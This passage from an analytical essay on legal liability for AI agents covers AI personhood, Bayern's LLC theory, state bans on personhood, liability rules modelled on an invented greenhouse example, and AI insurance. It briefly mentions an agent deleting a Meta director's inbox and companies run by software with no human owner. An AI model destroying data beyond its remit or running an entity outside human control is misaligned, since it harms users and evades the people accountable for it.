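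Salib and Goldstein's argument has little to do with today's purchasing agents, but it suggests how a court might influence a future AI system. As Leibo and colleagues point out, an AI that owns property has something to lose, so the threat of damages could deter it. The chain's agent, though, has no plans of its own for the money in its account. If a court emptied the account, the chain would bear the loss because it would have to refill it.

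### A shield for the people behind it

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, in *Of, For, and By the People*, call AI personhood "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". They warn that similar legal fictions sometimes led to abuse in the past, and that it would be hard to hold AI persons to account for violating other people's rights. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) summarises their main concern as "responsibility laundering", in which people shield themselves behind an autonomous proxy. Diamantis also proposed treating companies as the employers of their algorithms. The two positions are consistent, since both would keep the cost with a company.

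The collapse of the International Tin Council illustrates the danger. The council was an organisation of governments that propped up the price of tin by buying it. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing banks and brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member governments, but the House of Lords ruled in 1989 that the council was a separate legal person, so the governments that had created, directed and benefited from it did not have to pay its debts.

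The pottery could end up in the brokers' position. If its orders had been with an AI person that had $20,000 in its account, and the chain were not liable for that person, the pottery would lose $380,000.

A defender of AI personhood can reply that the chain could remain liable even if its agent were a legal person. A clerk is a legal person, and the chain still pays for the clerk's mistakes. Personhood would also remove the UKJT's main objection to vicarious liability, because an AI person could commit a wrong for which its employer was liable. A legislature could make the agent a legal person and the chain liable for its wrongs, and the pottery could then sue both.

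This reply is sound in theory, but the law would need careful drafting. Employers are generally not liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, so the chain would have a strong incentive to describe its agent as a contractor. If the legislature closed that loophole, the pottery would gain very little from also being able to sue the agent, because the chain would already owe the full amount. Making the chain directly liable for its software would be simpler.

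Bryson and colleagues' other concern, accountability, is harder to answer. Leibo and colleagues argue that penalties can correct a faulty AI or take it out of service, as well as deter. But the chain can switch off its purchasing agent at any time, and a regulator could order it to, without anyone putting the agent on trial.

### An AI in charge of a company

A company may already be able to give an AI system most of what legal personhood would give it. In 2016 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing laws on limited liability companies (LLCs) allow this. An LLC is a legal person whose owners, called members, normally risk only the money they put into it. The members can write its internal rules, set out in an operating agreement, largely as they like.

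On Bayern's theory, a founder sets up an LLC with an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program determines. The founder puts money into the company and then leaves it without members. The program then controls a legal person without being one itself. Blycha and colleagues explain that the agreement would give legal effect to the program's states, so no new law would be needed. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) adds that the American rules for forming an LLC do not explicitly require human agency.

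The founder's departure is the doubtful step. A model law that many states have adopted generally dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. A founder might avoid this by creating two companies that own each other. Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer and critic of the theory, doubts that courts would read the statutes so literally. Legislators wanted to give business owners flexibility, and a judge could well refuse to let founders use it to free software from owners altogether.

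Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, found the theory convincing and alarming. *Human Indignity* (2018) cites his paper "Algorithmic Entities" among several that describe such loopholes. LoPucki feared that companies controlled by algorithms would suit criminals and terrorists particularly well, because there might be no human to catch. He also doubted that American states would stop such companies, since states compete for company registration fees.

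Wyoming in 2021 and the Marshall Islands in 2022 deliberately moved in this direction by letting decentralised autonomous organisations register as legal entities. These are groups whose rules run partly as software on a blockchain. But as Blycha and colleagues point out, the laws recognise the organisation and not any autonomous system within it.

A business that wants to limit its liability can use an ordinary subsidiary. The garden-centre chain could set one up, put $20,000 in it, and have the purchasing agent order pots in the subsidiary's name. If the subsidiary broke its contract, the chain would normally lose only the $20,000. Courts can disregard the separation, for example if the chain had mixed the two companies' money or used the subsidiary to cheat creditors, but they are reluctant to do so. The chain would still be liable for its own carelessness.

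The pottery could protect itself by checking the subsidiary's accounts and asking the chain for a guarantee before making any pots. That is why *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) accepts companies built around AI systems only if any limit on liability is transparent and the usual rules of company law apply. Transparency would not help a pedestrian knocked over by the subsidiary's delivery robot, who would have had no chance to check the accounts or ask for a guarantee before the accident.

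### Laws that rule personhood out

Several American states have decided the question in advance:

| State | What the law or bill rules out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Counting AI as a "person" under the state's general definition | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Any government body granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, animals, plants, land or bodies of water | Law since 2024 |
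| Ohio (HB 469) | Legal personhood for AI, and AI systems owning property or managing companies | Bill introduced in 2025 |

Idaho's law provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", as Mukherjee and Chang quote it. AI was not the legislators' only concern, since the Idaho and Utah laws would also prevent a local river from gaining legal personhood, as the Whanganui River has in New Zealand. *Beyond Tools and Persons* calls the two laws reactive and argues that they show AI has no intermediate status. A legislature could still create one by amending its statutes.

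Bans on AI personhood do less to prevent blame-shifting than they seem to. They stop a company from offering its AI agent as a substitute defendant, which no American court would have accepted anyway. They don't stop the company from arguing that the agent's conduct was an independent cause and that nobody is liable. California's AB 316 bars that argument without addressing personhood. The bans also don't clearly prevent an AI system from controlling an LLC, because the legal person in that arrangement is the LLC.

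Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them legal personhood and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Owners and users would be responsible for the harm their AI systems cause, and developers could be liable for defects. Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican state representative, introduced the bill in September 2025, and the House sent it to its technology committee. It attracted attention mainly because it would also stop people from marrying AI systems. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the two-year legislative session ends on 31 December 2026.

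The ban on AI managers is clearly aimed at companies run by software, but it may not cover Bayern's version. His operating agreement requires the company to follow the program's output, as a company might agree to follow a published price index, but does not appoint the program to any post. An Ohio court might well disregard that distinction. But the company could register in another state, and American courts generally apply the law of the state of registration to a company's internal management.

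The Law Commission of England and Wales left the question open in its 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, which makes no proposals for reform. The paper describes legal personality as a radical way to close liability gaps, but raises the concern that developers could use AI persons to avoid liability themselves. Legislators would also have to decide which systems qualify and what rights and duties they have. The Commission thought granting AI legal personality might be premature, but worth discussing now because AI is developing so rapidly.

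## How each rule changes a company's reason to supervise its agents

If the AI person had only $20,000 in its account, the garden-centre chain would also have less reason to check the agent's work, because the agent's mistakes would cost the chain so little. A simple calculation shows how much other liability rules change the value of supervision to a company.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent runs the heating in the chain's greenhouses. A serious error would start a fire that spreads to the neighbouring warehouses and costs their owners $10 million. Without supervision, the chance of such a fire is 4% a year. If the chain spends $200,000 a year on engineers who check the agent's settings before they take effect, the chance falls to 1%. These figures are invented.

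Review cuts the expected harm from $400,000 a year to $100,000. It prevents $300,000 of harm for $200,000, so it is worth buying. Whether the chain will buy it depends on how much of the harm the chain has to pay for. Assume for now that the chain has no insurance and chooses whatever costs it least on average:

| Rule | Chain's yearly cost with review | Chain's yearly cost without review |
|---|---|---|
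| Strict or vicarious liability | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Negligence | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Strict liability, with an autonomous-AI defence that works half the time | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| AI as a legal person with $1 million, and the chain not liable | $210,000 | $40,000 |

Under strict liability, the chain pays for every fire, so review saves it $100,000 a year. Vicarious liability gives the same result if courts treat the agent's error as a wrong the chain is liable for.

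Under negligence, a chain that skipped the review would fail the Learned Hand test and pay for every fire. A chain that reviews spends $200,000 and owes nothing for the fires that still happen, so review saves it $200,000 overall, twice as much as under strict liability. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Shavell explains that proper care removes a company's liability under negligence but only makes liability less likely under strict liability. This stronger incentive depends on the court knowing how much supervision was reasonable, however, and nobody has good figures on that for AI agents.

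### When victims sometimes fail to collect

Suppose the chain is strictly liable but has a defence that the agent acted on its own, which succeeds with probability *q*. Review still costs $200,000, but it now saves the chain only (1 − *q*) × $300,000 in damages, so it costs more than it saves once *q* exceeds one third. Under negligence, review saves (1 − *q*) × $400,000, so it costs more than it saves only once *q* exceeds one half.

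The pure form of this defence will probably almost never succeed, but anything else that stops victims from collecting affects the chain's decision in the same way. The warehouse owners may be unable to prove what caused the fire. Victims may not know who ran the agent, as happened to Scott Shambaugh, or may choose not to sue, as Hugging Face did. Together these obstacles could push *q* above one third even in a state that bans the defence.

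### A defendant that cannot pay

If the agent is a legal person with $1 million and the chain is not liable, the chain would not buy review, because it costs $200,000 and reduces the expected loss from the account by only $30,000, or 3% of the balance. The account would have to hold about $6.7 million for review to pay for itself.

A defendant with too few assets to pay the damages is judgment-proof. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats liability for $100,000 the same as liability for $30,000. Start-ups and subsidiaries with little money raise the same problem as an AI with legal personhood.

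The negligence rule works slightly better with poor defendants. If the account could lose money only when the chain had skipped the review, $5 million would be enough to make review worthwhile, because 4% of $5 million is $200,000. Shavell proves a general version of this result, but he assumes that taking care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) examines how much depends on that assumption. It makes little difference here, because if the account also had to pay for the review, the threshold under strict liability would fall to $6.6 million, still well above $5 million.

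Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes defendants who escape liability from defendants who cannot pay, which economists used to treat as the same problem. The distinction matters for AI agents because the remedies differ. If half of all victims fail to collect, a court could in principle double the damages for the others, and the companies in the chain would again face the full expected cost. Doubling the damages would not help against an AI person that has only $1 million and already owes more than that.

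A legislature could require every AI person to hold a minimum amount of money. But a small nursery might be willing and able to pay for the $100,000 of harm expected each year without having $6.7 million to set aside. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can shut out companies like this. A regulator could instead order the chain to carry out the review, but the chain would still pay almost nothing for the fires that still happened.

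Another remedy is to extend liability to someone who has more money and can control the risk. Here that would be the chain, which would again save $100,000 a year by paying for review.

### Whether to run the agent at all

Suppose the agent saves the chain $250,000 a year in fuel and wages. Even with review, the agent costs $300,000 a year, including expected fire damage, so the chain and its neighbours would together be $50,000 a year better off without it.

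Under strict liability, the chain bears the whole $300,000 and switches the agent off. Under negligence, it spends $200,000 on review, owes nothing for the remaining fires and makes $50,000 a year. The warehouse owners bear the $100,000 of expected losses. As Shavell notes, negligence can encourage too much of a risky activity even when the company could pay for all the harm.

The lawyer Hawthorne raises the same concern in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questioning whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk from AI agents. In this example, though, the two rules lead to different decisions only if the agent is worth between $200,000 and $300,000 a year. If it is worth more, the chain reviews and runs it under either rule, and the rule determines only who pays for the remaining fires.

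The other two arrangements are worse. If the autonomous-AI defence works half the time, the chain runs the agent without review and makes $50,000. If the agent is a legal person with $1 million, the chain makes $210,000, and the warehouse owners can expect $360,000 a year in uncompensated losses.

### When the vendor could do it more cheaply

The calculation so far treats the chain as the only company that can prevent a fire. The vendor might be able to do it for much less, for example with a fixed temperature limit that costs $20,000 a year per customer and works as well as the engineers. A strictly liable chain would pay for that limit if it knew about it and could tell that it worked. But the vendor has little reason to develop it if its contract caps its liability at a year's fees. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published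 by the Washington think tank CSIS, such caps shift the remaining risk to deployers.

Making only the vendor strictly liable would create the opposite problem, because the chain would owe nothing for a fire. It would save $200,000 by dismissing the engineers, even if they caught errors that no temperature limit could prevent.

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability. A robot's operator would pay for accidents caused by the operator's own carelessness, and victims would bear losses caused by theirs. The manufacturer would pay for every accident in which neither was careless.

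Under this rule, the chain would face the same choice as under negligence and would buy the review. The vendor would bear the remaining $100,000 of expected harm, so it would gain from any improvement that cost less than the harm it prevented. If $30,000 of further testing halved the remaining risk, the vendor would save $50,000 in damages. Nobody would have to prove that the vendor had been careless, which Guerra and colleagues think is important because a court can hardly judge how much safety research a manufacturer should have done.

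The rule could also indirectly discourage wasteful use. If the vendor adds its expected $100,000 of damages to the chain's fee, the agent again costs the chain $300,000 a year, and a chain that gains only $250,000 from it will stop using it. Guerra and colleagues argue that costs pass more easily from manufacturer to operator than the reverse, because a manufacturer can measure how much a customer uses a robot, but a customer can hardly measure how safe the robot is. This seems especially true of AI agents, since vendors often run them on their own servers and already charge by use.

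*Robotic Torts* (Guerra, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) restates the proposal, but no country has tried it. The economic model assumes the manufacturer is a single company, whereas an AI agent usually has a vendor and a separate developer, who would dispute which of them should pay. It also assumes that a human operator has some control over the robot and that manufacturers compete on price. A small vendor may be judgment-proof too.

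### Nominal reviews and deliberate ignorance

Suppose the chain replaces its engineers with one part-time employee who approves every setting within seconds. This costs $20,000 a year and reduces the chance of a fire only from 4% to 3.9%. Under strict liability, this nominal review raises the chain's total cost from $400,000 to $410,000. Under negligence, the chain pays only the $20,000 if the court mistakes the review for reasonable care. The stronger incentive under negligence is therefore to satisfy a court, which produces real supervision only if the court can distinguish it from nominal review.

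A rule that makes companies liable only for risks they knew about creates a worse incentive, because it gives them a reason not to test their agents. If the chain tests its agent and discovers the 4% risk, it must spend $200,000 on review or expect to pay $400,000 in damages. If it never tests the agent, it pays nothing. The federal hacking law and Hawley and Murphy's recklessness bill both create some of this incentive. The doctrine of wilful blindness reduces it, but mainly for companies that already suspected something. Ordinary negligence gives the chain less reason to avoid testing, because the court asks what it should have known.

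The same incentives affect record-keeping. Under a negligence rule, a company with careful engineers wants a log of how long they spent on each check, because the log is its best defence, while a company whose review is nominal would prefer to have no log. If liability depends on what the company knew, even a careful company may worry that every warning it records will become evidence against it.

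Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturer residual liability to produce better records. The manufacturer pays unless somebody else was careless, so it has good reason to build in a recorder like an aircraft's black box, and it is better placed than a victim to collect the evidence. But a manufacturer that designs the log will be more eager to record its customers' hasty approvals than its own software's mistakes, so a legislature that adopted the rule might also need to specify what the log contains.

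### When liability deters useful agents

Under strict liability, the chain switches off the agent that is worth $250,000 a year to it, which is the right result if the chain receives all the benefit. But if the agent also saves customers $100,000 a year through lower prices, its total benefit is $350,000, more than its cost of $300,000. A strictly liable chain would still switch it off, because the chain itself gains only $250,000. Under negligence, the chain would keep it running. Damages that exceed the real harm would also make companies too cautious.

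*Punishing Robots* reviews empirical studies on liability and innovation, and considers how liability rules may affect the rate and direction of innovation in robots and AI. The direction matters because a vendor facing heavy liability might build safer agents rather than fewer agents.

### Why insurers need to see the supervision

Insurance can restore the incentive to review, but only if the insurer can check whether the review takes place. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, $10 million of cover for the chain would cost $100,000 a year with review and $400,000 without. If the insurer can confirm that the engineers are doing the review, it can offer the lower premium, and the chain saves $100,000 a year after paying them.

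If the insurer cannot tell how much care each customer takes, it has to charge them all the same premium. The chain can then dismiss the engineers without paying more. The insurer expects this and charges $400,000. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance may reduce care in this case, because without it the company would at least risk its own money.

If insurance is voluntary, some companies that need it will not buy it. If an AI person with $1 million bought full cover, nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that the AI person could not have paid itself. Shavell's model predicts that defendants with few assets will often decline insurance for this reason.

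Insurers today are in much the same position as the insurer that cannot see the engineers. CSIS reports that they do not know which AI models their customers run, how the customers govern them or whether the claimed safeguards exist. The actuary Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents' thin audit trails and unpredictable behavior are two basic obstacles to pricing the risk. In one of his examples, an agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, and reconstructing what it did and why was not straightforward.

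### Policies that exclude AI

Many insurers have responded by preparing to stop covering AI. Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) describes them:

| Exclusion | What the insurer no longer covers if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
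| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for a company's products and completed work |

The exclusions define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”. If the heating agent uses a language model, the first exclusion could well leave the chain without cover for the burnt warehouses. Another insurer, Berkley, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for policies that cover professional mistakes and company directors. It applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that somebody else's content came from AI.

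CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. Insurers with approval may not be using them, however, and someone who helped write the ISO exclusions told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. A policy with no AI exclusion may cover AI losses simply because it doesn't mention them.

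Insurers that cover cyberattacks have mostly clarified their policies without excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But these policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in, so they may not cover damage an agent does with access its deployer gave it. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for costly decisions by agents working as designed.

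The chain might find that none of these policies covers the cancelled flowerpot orders. A cyber insurer might say that nobody had broken into anything, and a general liability insurer might say that lost sales are not property damage. If the chain's professional liability policy had an exclusion like Berkley's, that insurer could refuse to pay because an AI agent had sent the cancellations. If a court then rejected the chain's attempt to blame the AI, the chain could have to pay for the losses itself.

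CSIS fears that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, because many businesses treat uninsurable activities as prohibited and refuse to work with uninsured suppliers. This is plausible for large companies with a lot to lose. A start-up with few assets may run its agents uninsured, as Shavell's model suggests, unless its customers demand proof of insurance. Exclusions might therefore deter some of the more careful deployers while leaving victims of the poorest deployers with nothing to collect.

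### New cover and the records it requires

Other insurers are offering AI liability coverage. In November 2026, Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents, aimed at losses outside standard cyber and general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* describes a similar product from HSB, part of the German group Munich Re.

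Some start-ups combine insurance with supervision. Harbor, which had raised $10 million by October, wants to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Mount first scans a customer's agents and tests them with simulated attacks, according to its announcement on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor. It then helps fix the weaknesses and insures the remaining risk.

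Established insurers have generally relied on less direct evidence. Beazley's underwriters require customers to answer structured questions about how they govern AI. Munich Re went further with one mortgage-screening tool, evaluating the tool itself before insuring its performance. CSIS says AI insurance still has no equivalent of the standard questionnaires that became a security checklist for companies buying cyber insurance, so a deployer cannot yet look up which records it will need.

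The worked example suggests that an insurer would need to know the agent's permissions and see a log of each proposed change and the time an engineer spent checking it. A questionnaire could establish that the chain employs engineers, but not whether they review the agent's changes. If such a log secured the lower premium, the chain would save money as long as the log cost less than $100,000 a year, because review and insurance together cost $300,000 and insurance without review costs $400,000.

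Continuous monitoring like Harbor's could be even better at exposing reviews that exist only in name. But its logs might help the warehouse owners in a lawsuit, so a deployer with something to hide may prefer to go uninsured. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify companies' safeguards. It also proposes a national database of AI incidents so that insurers can estimate how often they happen.

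Even with better records, some losses would remain uninsurable. CSIS reports that the new policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would cover the greenhouse fire, but lawsuits against AI companies already involve billions. Insurers also worry that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once. An insurer can spread the risk of fires across many unrelated greenhouses, but not if the same software runs the heating in all of them.

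### The rules compared

The table shows how the rules would work in the greenhouse example for a chain without insurance.

| Rule | Who pays for the fire | Chain's incentive to review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict or vicarious liability for the deployer | The chain | Saves $100,000 a year | Can deter agents that mainly benefit others |
| Negligence | The chain if it was careless, otherwise the warehouse owners | Saves $200,000 a year | Courts may accept a nominal review, and companies may run agents that cost more than they are worth |
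| Strict liability with an autonomous-AI defence that works half the time | The chain in half of cases, otherwise the warehouse owners | Loses $50,000 a year | Makes it cheaper to leave the agent unsupervised |
| AI as a legal person with $1 million, and the chain not liable | The AI's account up to $1 million, then the warehouse owners | Loses $170,000 a year | Lets the chain choose how little to put at risk |
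| Liability only for known risks | The chain if it knew, otherwise the warehouse owners | None if the chain avoids finding out | Discourages testing and record-keeping |
| Strict liability for the vendor alone | The vendor | Loses $200,000 a year | Leaves the deployer no reason to supervise |
| Manufacturer residual liability | The chain if it was careless, otherwise the vendor | Saves $200,000 a year | Untested, and courts may still accept a nominal review |
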